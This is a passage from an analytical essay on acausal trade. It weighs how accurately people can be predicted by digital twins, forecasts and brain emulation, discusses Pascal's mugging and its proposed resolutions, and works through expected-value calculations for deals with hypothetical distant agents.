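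Small failures matter more in groups, because Payor's lemma concerns whether everyone cooperates. If each person follows the rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, everyone in a group of three follows it 73% of the time, and everyone in a group of ten only 35%. Unlike a simulation or a statistical forecast, the lemma in its ordinary form can't allow for occasional lapses, because step 3 requires everyone to follow the rule without exception.

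A distant partner could instead prove that anyone who follows a certain rule will pay $200, then estimate whether a particular person follows it. Suppose the partner correctly recognises 60% of those who would pay but mistakes half of those who would refuse for followers of the rule. Its D is then 0.1, half of what the deal for a $1,000 benefit requires, however rigorous the proof is. To reach 0.2, the partner needs better evidence about which people will keep to the rule when it costs them money. It must be able to predict how people behave, but it doesn't need to simulate anyone's brain.

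## How accurately people can be predicted

Most measurements of how well a machine can predict a particular person come from social science. Researchers give a language model a description of someone, have it answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. The participants in these studies didn't have to decide whether to pay a distant stranger, so the results can't be compared directly with the accuracy a deal requires.

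### Interviews with a thousand people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and a 2026 revision uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five economic games for money. Two weeks later they repeated all three. The model received the interview, the survey answers or both, but never the answer it had to predict.

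The table shows how often each method matched a participant's first answer on 150 survey questions.

| Method | Matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model trained further on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
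| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 2024 version became known for a figure of 85%, which is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers predicted correctly. On this scale, an accuracy of 72.8% becomes 92%. But always giving the most common answer scores 75%, and that uses no information about the individual. A more informative comparison measures how far each model's raw accuracy exceeds that of the most common answer. The participants' own consistency exceeds it by 20.2 percentage points. The model with both the interview and the survey answers covers 13.5 of those points, or two-thirds, and the model with only demographic facts covers about a twentieth.

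Dividing by consistency also treats people's changes of mind as unpredictable. That is reasonable for a model working from an old interview, but a simulation of someone's brain at the moment of choice might capture the mood or passing thought that changed their answer, so its accuracy could exceed the retest figure.

Part of the success came from how much the interviews revealed. The answer to about one question in ten appeared in the interview, and for about four in ten the interview gave a basis for inferring it. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Inferences like this are predictions, but they depend on the person having said something relevant.

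### What the averages hide

A "digital twin" is a model meant to answer new questions as one particular person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides a public dataset for building them, with over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Its twins matched people's answers 87% as accurately as people matched their own when asked again.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's, so answering 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%. A model given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

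The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. A correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average across outcomes was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts alone.

The study with the two-hour interviews originally reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting high answers to questions where nearly everyone gives them. Correlations across people on a single question avoid this problem.

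In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested how much of the twins' accuracy comes from predicting the average answer. In all four datasets, using the average of the other participants' answers as the prediction was more accurate than the language model. Once they subtracted the average from both the model's predictions and the real answers, the predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the remaining differences between people.

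A model could in principle predict those differences much better, because they don't seem to be mostly noise. In one dataset, the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation persisted. Most of this stable part was specific to a person and a question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of it, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

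The twins contained some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues assigned each participant's predictions to somebody else, the share explained in the new studies fell from 4.44% to almost nothing. But fuller descriptions, other models and further training on human answers still left most of the stable differences unexplained. The personal records held more information than the language model used, since a standard statistical method explained 9% using the same records, though it could also learn from other participants' answers to the question.

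These results seem hard to reconcile with the two-thirds achieved by the model that had interviews and survey answers. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Ahn and colleagues found that the model predicted people's support for policies far better than it predicted their other answers, even though both sets contained similar amounts of stable variation. A model seems to predict best when the person has already expressed views on something closely related to the question.

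### Choices with money at stake

In the economic games, which included a prisoner's dilemma, more information about people did not make the simulations more accurate. Park and colleagues measured average error on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, and the simulation that used both interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

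Models trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24 or 0.25 by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so they did little to distinguish one person from another.

The simulated players also chose the most profitable option more often than real people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when incentives change. The simulations may still have captured differences between people, since a model can rank people correctly and have a large average error because it overestimates everyone's selfishness. But the result is a reason not to treat accuracy on opinion surveys as a guide to what someone would do with their savings.

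Centaur, a language model trained further on psychological experiments, looks more promising. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained it on data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. Its average score on the tenth of participants held back for testing corresponds to giving a probability of about 64% to the choice they made. The figure was about 56% for the same model without the extra training and about 57% for specialised psychological models.

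These are averages over tasks with different numbers of options, and in most of them Centaur was given the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. A predictor would have no earlier rounds to learn from if the person received a single strange offer. However, Centaur also predicted choices in tasks it had not trained on, including logical reasoning problems.

Followers of FDT would also want to know how Centaur gets its answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about inferring from Centaur's predictive success that it shares the mechanisms of human thought. If it doesn't share them, there may be little logical dependence between its predictions and people's decisions, even when the predictions are accurate.

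### Forecasts after a conversation

People can also forecast each other. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had small groups of strangers talk for up to half an hour, then play a prisoner's dilemma in private and forecast what the others would do. Of the players forecast to cooperate, 81% did, while 57% of those forecast to defect defected.

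About 74% of players cooperated, so always forecasting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time. Players' actual forecasts were only slightly more accurate, at about 76%, but they did distinguish cooperators from defectors to some extent. The percentages imply that players forecast cooperation for 89% of those who cooperated and 60% of those who defected, so D, the difference between these rates, was about 0.29.

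In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 1, 15 and 0, a replica had to match the person's choice more than 62.5% of the time. If a partner in that game forecasts as well as Frank's players did, and cooperates whenever it forecasts cooperation, a person who cooperates can expect 8.9 and one who defects about 9.4. Defecting is slightly better, even though the partner's forecasts are right 76% of the time. A partner with the same D that made both kinds of error equally often would match the person's choice about 65% of the time, which is above the threshold, so cooperating would be better.

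Later studies suggest the ability is real but may be weaker in other settings. In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay again found that people who talked face to face, knowing the game would follow, made better-than-chance forecasts. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed people a prisoner's dilemma from a television game show. On average, viewers put the chance of cooperation only seven percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. If a partner delivered a benefit with a probability equal to the viewers' estimate, D would be 0.07.

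Binz and colleagues also had Centaur take the role of a person forecasting moves in four economic games. It predicted human players' moves correctly 64% of the time, close to the 62.5% in the example. The 64% figure combines correct forecasts of both choices, so nobody can calculate D from it.

Frank's players had also met, so they could watch each other's faces, and their conversation may have changed what some of them did. Distant trading partners can't see each other's faces or influence each other by talking.

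### Turning a published figure into D

For a choice between two options, there is an exact link between D and the correlation r across people:

D = r × (spread of the forecasts / spread of the choices),

where spread means the standard deviation. If the forecasts vary as much as the choices do, D equals r. With the twins' average correlation of 0.197, D would be just under the 0.2 that the $200 deal requires. In the same set of new studies, however, the twins' answers typically varied only 63% as much as people's answers. At that ratio, D falls to about 0.12.

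This is only an illustration, since most of the 164 outcomes weren't choices between two options and none was an acausal deal. To measure D properly, researchers would need to make people the actual offer with real money, record the forecasts before anyone chose, and report the results separately for payers and refusers. They would also need many participants, because if 5% of 1,000 people paid, there would be only 50 payers. If a model recognised half of them, the margin of error on that rate alone would be about 14 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a D of 0.2 from 0.3.

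The result would still be an average over everyone in the study, and self-knowledge could lower it for a particular person. In the extreme case, someone with their twin's data and program could run the twin before choosing, and D would then be zero for them under EDT.

A superintelligence could presumably predict people more accurately than current language models do from the same information, so these figures don't set an upper limit on how accurate a distant party might be. They do show that knowing hundreds of facts about someone is not enough by itself to predict them accurately.

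### Copying a brain

A predictor that copied a person's brain wouldn't need to infer the choice from interviews. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined what this would take in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They distinguished 11 levels of detail:

1. Computational modules, such as separate systems for vision and memory
2. Connections between brain regions
3. The average activity of groups of neurons
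4. Individual neurons firing and signalling to each other
5. The electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron
6. Concentrations of small molecules in the cells
7. Concentrations of proteins
8. The states of protein complexes
9. The positions of those complexes
10. The random behaviour of single molecules
11. Quantum effects

Most experts at the workshop that led to the roadmap thought that an emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second at level 4 and about 10²² at level 5. If level 4 is detailed enough, a simulator can ignore almost all the chemistry.

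They also distinguished emulating a typical human brain from emulating a particular one. Emulating a typical brain would be a huge achievement but of little use for a deal with one person, because it would give the same forecast for everyone who had been told the same things.

The detail required depends on the purpose. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a duplicate needs only the causal powers relevant to what is being studied, and counts an artificial heart as a duplicate even though it isn't the same kind of thing as a natural heart. A simulation, as the paper defines it, needs even less, because it only has to share a mathematical structure with its target. A computer could therefore predict a choice without containing anything like living neurons.

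No one has emulated a human brain, so no one has measured how accurately an emulation would predict a person. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't include everything that determines how neurons respond. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or at most about 5,000 including neighbouring fields. The report doesn't address whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality, which is close to what a predictor would need to know.

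### Working from a dead person's records

If someone died long ago and their brain has decayed, a future simulator can't scan it and has to work from surviving records, such as letters, photographs, purchases and posts. If those records show whether the person did what the simulator wanted, it doesn't need a simulation. Otherwise, it has to infer what the records leave out.

More computing power can't reveal a difference between people that their records don't show. Suppose two people left identical records, but one would have paid a blackmailer and the other would have refused. A method that uses only the records can't tell them apart. It could simulate a million possible versions of either person and count how many pay, but this would only give a probability that the person would have paid.

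For example, suppose the records sort people into two groups of equal size, and 70% of the first group would pay but only 30% of the second. If nothing else in the records distinguishes payers from refusers, the best possible forecast is right 70% of the time and has a D of 0.4. More computing power would not improve it. A D of 0.4 is twice what the $200 deal requires, but it applies only to someone who doesn't know which group they are in.

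Surviving records are also rarely the ones a predictor would choose. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that the leading digital twins rely on data researchers collected to build them, and that published work lacked twins made from records companies already hold. A small record may predict ordinary attitudes nearly as well as a large one. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the best evidence of how someone will answer a particular question is how they answered it before, and very few people leave a record of how they respond to acausal offers.

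### Whether the physical state can be copied

Even a scan of a living brain might miss something that affects the person's choice. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) explores the possibility that physics makes a complete copy impossible. He starts from the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, by which no process can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices depended on such states, a predictor couldn't copy the states without already knowing them, and measuring them would generally disturb them.

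For this to matter, the brain would have to amplify tiny quantum events into differences in behaviour. A small disturbance might affect whether a sodium-ion channel opens, then whether a neuron fires, and eventually what the person does. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't be enough for Aaronson's purposes, because a predictor could still calculate the odds. He therefore suggests that some of these states, which he calls "freebits", might go back to the beginning of the universe and be impossible to assign probabilities to. Economists call uncertainty of this kind Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

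Aaronson offers this as a possibility, not an established fact about brains. He thinks studying microscopic noise in sodium-ion channels might help settle whether it is true, and that introspection can't. If it is true, no predictor could forecast everything a person does, and the perfect replicas of people in many discussions of acausal trade could not exist.

But a deal doesn't require a perfect replica. Suppose a scan captures everything except the freebits, which make one choice in five unrelated to the scan's forecast. If the forecast is otherwise perfect and the freebits don't change how common payment is, D is still 0.8. The $200 deal would stay worthwhile until more than four choices in five depended on freebits. In Newcomb's problem, the limit is 999 in 1,000.

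In *Quantum Computing since Democritus*, Aaronson describes a simple program that predicts which of two keys a person will press next, using only the keys they have already pressed. It was right about 70% of the time, even when people tried to be unpredictable.

Knightian uncertainty makes D harder to determine, because if nobody can assign a probability to the freebits, nobody can calculate exactly how often they change a choice. But a limit on their influence would still give a lower bound on D. If they affect at most half of a person's choices and the scan forecasts the rest correctly, D is at least 0.5 on the same assumptions. Freebits would probably matter most when someone is almost evenly torn between paying and refusing, and least when they have a firm reason for their choice.

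## When large stakes seem to make slight accuracy enough

Incomplete records, crude digital twins and quantum uncertainty can all lower a model's discrimination, D, but seldom reduce it to zero. The threshold that D must exceed, c/g, shrinks towards zero as the benefit grows, so even a tiny D can be enough. Suppose a model forecasts payment for 50.0001% of the people who pay and 50% of those who refuse. Its D is one in a million, too low for almost any practical use, but someone would still have a reason to pay $200 for any benefit worth more than $200 million.

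A large enough promised benefit can also matter to a person who thinks it very unlikely that a distant party exists or that it has modelled them. In acausal trade, nobody has to make the promise, because the person imagines the offer, and it can be as large as they can imagine.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky replaced the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger asks for five dollars and says he will otherwise use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people.

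*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the threat into a promise. In it, Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that a mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. That offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

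The problem remains even if the story is very improbable. Under a common formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe gets a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which is low enough to dismiss a stranger who offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But he can offer to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives instead. Writing that number takes a few more symbols, not another 10¹⁰⁰ bits, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's figure was too small to show this, since he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸.

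*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of ignoring all threats would deal with Yudkowsky's stranger but not with Bostrom's, who offers a reward. The more general replies change how the calculation treats value or probability, and each has a drawback.

### Limits on value

If no outcome can be worth more than a billion times what a person gives up, c/g can't fall below one in a billion, and a deal with a lower chance of success is never worth taking. There is also a technical reason for such a limit. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Pascal's Mugging*, Peter de Blanc proved that the expected utility of any outcome is undefined for an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and puts no limit on how good outcomes can be. But the limit has to be fairly low to help, because, as Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*,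 someone with a high enough limit would still pay the mugger.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that setting a limit means refusing a swap that looks good. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

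Someone who puts a limit on value will stop swapping once the years on offer are worth nearly as much as anything could be. After that, they will refuse even a slightly higher risk for any number of extra years. Beckstead and Thomas call this timid, and they call it reckless to give up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. They prove that every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. In a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

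For threats, the limit has to be on how bad things can get, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially hard to accept. An extra year of a bad life doesn't seem any less bad because many others came before it. So a limit on value is a weaker defence against acausal blackmail than against promises. Kosonen adds that applying such a limit to a population's total welfare can favour prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

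### Probabilities that shrink as the stakes grow

Bostrom's Pascal says early on that he would be much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this. If the chance of delivery falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested why the prior probability of being the one who chooses might fall in proportion to the number of people affected. If the fate of a trillion people depends on one person's choice, almost everyone involved is one of the trillion, and very few are in a position to choose. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 follow-up to his original post. Under this penalty, the number of lives a mugger mentions makes no difference. Only the strength of his evidence matters, and an imagined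 acausal partner supplies none.

Yudkowsky also describes how the penalty can go wrong. Even after the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, the person refuses to believe that he can save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ people, because overcoming the penalty would require about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than any human could take in. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that fit everything telescopes have recorded about dark energy. The person rejects them too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could create that many people, and so that people alive today could affect them all. Still, Yudkowsky couldn't think of a better way to set prior probabilities than to penalise both complexity and leverage.

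*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) raises a different difficulty. In it, Pascal chooses odds that shrink roughly in proportion to the size of the promise, so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day of bliss to him. The mugger replies that whenever he would promise x days, his Boss will have 2ˣ other people silently promise the same, and the expected value no longer has a limit. Pascal can pick odds that fall even faster, but he admits that he would do so only to keep his wallet. Someone who adjusted their odds each time they thought of a more generous acausal partner would likewise be doing so only to avoid the deal.

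### Ignoring small probabilities

Treating any probability below some level as zero invites exploitation. Someone who ignored chances of one in 20 or less would accept a bet on a 20-sided die that pays a penny on 19 of the faces and costs them everything they own on the other. A much lower cutoff makes the bet harder to set up but doesn't remove the problem. Kosonen describes a sequence of choices, known as a money pump, that can leave people who ignore small probabilities certain to lose.

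It is also unclear where to put the cutoff. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million, so the cutoff should presumably be lower. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled place to put it but admits that some arbitrariness remains. And one can divide any risk into possibilities unlikely enough to ignore. Hiller and Hasan's mugger might knock Pascal out in exactly ten seconds, or a quadrillionth of a second later, and so on. Each possibility is extremely unlikely, but together they give Pascal good reason to step back.

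Another response is to stop calculating. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. Most people would probably treat the mugger this way. But the paper gives no threshold for how large a value must be before the theory fails, and the stakes of acausal deals vary widely.

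### Agents with opposite demands

Hiller and Hasan's own solution keeps the calculation but adds the unlikely rewards for refusing to pay, which Pascal had left out. He had considered only the rewards for handing over his wallet because those were the ones the mugger mentioned. In their story, a stranger asks how Pascal knows that the other people in the alley are on the mugger's side. One of them might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. As far as Pascal can tell, the unlikely rewards for keeping his wallet are worth just as much as those for handing it over, so the two cancel out and he keeps his money. Ordinary small risks don't cancel out, because people often know which choice reduces them. For example, stepping away from the mugger reduces the chance of a blow to the head.

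Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of reply. He thought it worked against Pascal's original wager because infinite rewards are all the same size and different gods can cancel each other out. Finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and with enough lives at stake, even the smallest difference in probability determines the decision.

An early commenter on his post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely at all. Another answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Someone then objected that this mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, and that if he is one, he began with an outrageous lie to get money. Hiller and Hasan go further, arguing that a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger doesn't have them. An acausal partner,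 unlike the mugger, hasn't said anything that could make one outcome more likely than the other.

Those who think the opposing threats don't cancel out have to rely on what such agents are likely to want. *Is acausal extortion possible?* argues that aliens with very different aims would still pursue many of the same means, so their demands would not be random. It adds that the cancellation argument is hardly comforting, because it implies torture whatever one does. Even if so, a punishment that is equally likely either way gives no reason to choose one act over another.

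Horosphere made a related argument that a future AI whose goal is to fill the universe with one kind of object is unlikely to have a counterpart with exactly the opposite goal. Horosphere also argued that the AIs humans might build are a small sample of all possible minds and are probably similar to one another. Horosphere thought the AI in Roko's post was more likely than its rivals to act on such a threat because many more people have thought about that AI. Others argue that an AI that rewards people for building it is more likely to exist than one that punishes them for building it.

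These arguments give some reason to doubt that the probabilities match exactly, but there are also reasons to expect an imbalance the other way. Interstice replied that what most humans have heard of has very little influence on which AI gets built. If attempts to give AIs human values sometimes succeed and otherwise produce more or less random values, AIs with roughly human values might be the largest group. Interstice also thought that many possible AIs would have an incentive to act against people who give in, since giving in to one extortionist encourages the rest. And an AI that rewards its builders is more likely to exist only if people respond to the reward, which the argument was supposed to show.

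We have even less evidence about agents in other universes. The critic who imagined the distant superintelligence EGBERT also imagined an EGBERT-2 that runs just as many simulations but wants something else. Someone who believes in EGBERT because they think all possible worlds exist has to believe in EGBERT-2 too, and would need to know which is more common. Interstice concluded that nobody has a good enough model of the subject to say. Horosphere agreed that much was uncertain but still thought the simplest threat was the most likely. Horosphere may be right that the probabilities differ, but people have thought carefully about only a few of the agents that might exist, so any ranking may reflect which ones came to mind first.

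### A chance below 1 in 10²⁴

One can also dismiss a threat by arguing that the chance of follow-through is too small for any realistic punishment to matter. Soares argues this way in claiming that a superintelligence could push that chance below 1 in 10²⁴, and his argument relies on people being unable to recognise a bluff.

If he is right, a punishment would have to be more than 10²⁴ times as bad as complying to give anyone a reason to comply, even someone certain that the AI would exist and would model them perfectly. That rules out most threats, but not those in Pascal's mugging, where the stakes are far larger.

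A more serious problem is that the figure describes what the AI could be sure of, while the person deciding must also allow for a mistake in the argument. Suppose they think the argument has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, there is a 1% chance the AI follows through. They should then put the chance of follow-through at no less than 1 in 100 million, which is ten quadrillion times higher than 1 in 10²⁴. Soares gave no calculation that would justify more confidence than this, and Horosphere, who read about his answer later, asked why anyone should be so sure. But if the argument is wrong about one AI, it is presumably also wrong about AIs with opposite demands, so the person has to compare them again.

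### A full assessment

Many imagined deals involve neither absurdly small probabilities nor absurdly large rewards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain agent exists and makes them an offer, and a 10% chance that it models them if it does. The model has a D of 0.2, the benefit is worth 10,000 times the cost, and the agent always keeps its word. The expected benefit of acting is

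0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000c = 2c.

Acting raises the person's chance of getting a benefit of 10,000c by 1 in 5,000. The expected gain is therefore 2c, twice the cost, so they should act. None of the limits on value or probability clearly changes this answer. An increase of 1 in 5,000 is far too large to ignore, and a benefit of 10,000c may be well below the most they could value.

Now suppose a second agent makes the opposite demand, giving the same benefit to people it expects to refuse. It is otherwise identical, but its chance of existing and making the offer is 0.6%. By acting, the person loses 1.2c in expected benefit from this agent, which reduces the total expected benefit of acting to 0.8c. That is less than the cost, so they should refuse.

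The table shows the expected benefit of acting when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same. Acting is worthwhile if this benefit is greater than c.

| Input | Original value | Half | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the agent that rewards acting | 1% | −0.2c | 2.8c |
| Chance of the agent that rewards refusing | 0.6% | 1.4c | −0.4c |
| Chance that either agent models the person | 10% | 0.4c | 1.6c |
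| D | 0.2 | 0.4c | 1.6c |
| Benefit | 10,000c | 0.4c | 1.6c |

Changing any of the five inputs in the table can reverse the decision, but the two chances of existence matter most. Acting becomes worthwhile if the first agent's chance rises from 1% to just over 1.1%, or if the second's falls from 0.6% to just under 0.5%. D would have to rise by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.25, for the same result. Only the two chances can make the expected benefit negative, because the other three inputs multiply the difference between them.

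It is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish a 0.6% chance that an unseen agent exists from a 0.5% chance. If both estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the expected benefit of acting could be anywhere from −2.9c to 5.6c. Two people could start from slightly different guesses, follow the same steps equally honestly, and reach opposite conclusions.

Someone who is uncertain about the inputs can average over that uncertainty. If their average estimates are 1% and 0.6%, they should refuse, however wide the range. But the averages are guesses too, and thinking of one more possible agent could reverse the answer. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and considers how far this would help him plan for future muggings. In this example,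 a mistake of a tenth of a percentage point about one agent is enough to matter.

More accurate models wouldn't settle whether the person should act. If both agents could predict the person perfectly, D would be 1, and the expected benefit of acting would rise from 0.8c to 4c. The person should then act only if they put the opposing agent's chance below 0.9%. If they put it at 1.2%, acting is a mistake at any level of accuracy, and the expected loss grows as the models improve. Excluding the cost of acting, that loss is 0.4c when D is 0.2 and 2c when D is 1.

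Raising the stakes has the same effect. If the benefit is a billion times the cost and D is 0.2 again, acting is worthwhile whenever the first agent's probability of existing exceeds the second's by more than 0.000005 percentage points. The person then needs to know almost nothing about the models' accuracy, but still needs to know which of two agents they have never observed is more likely to exist.
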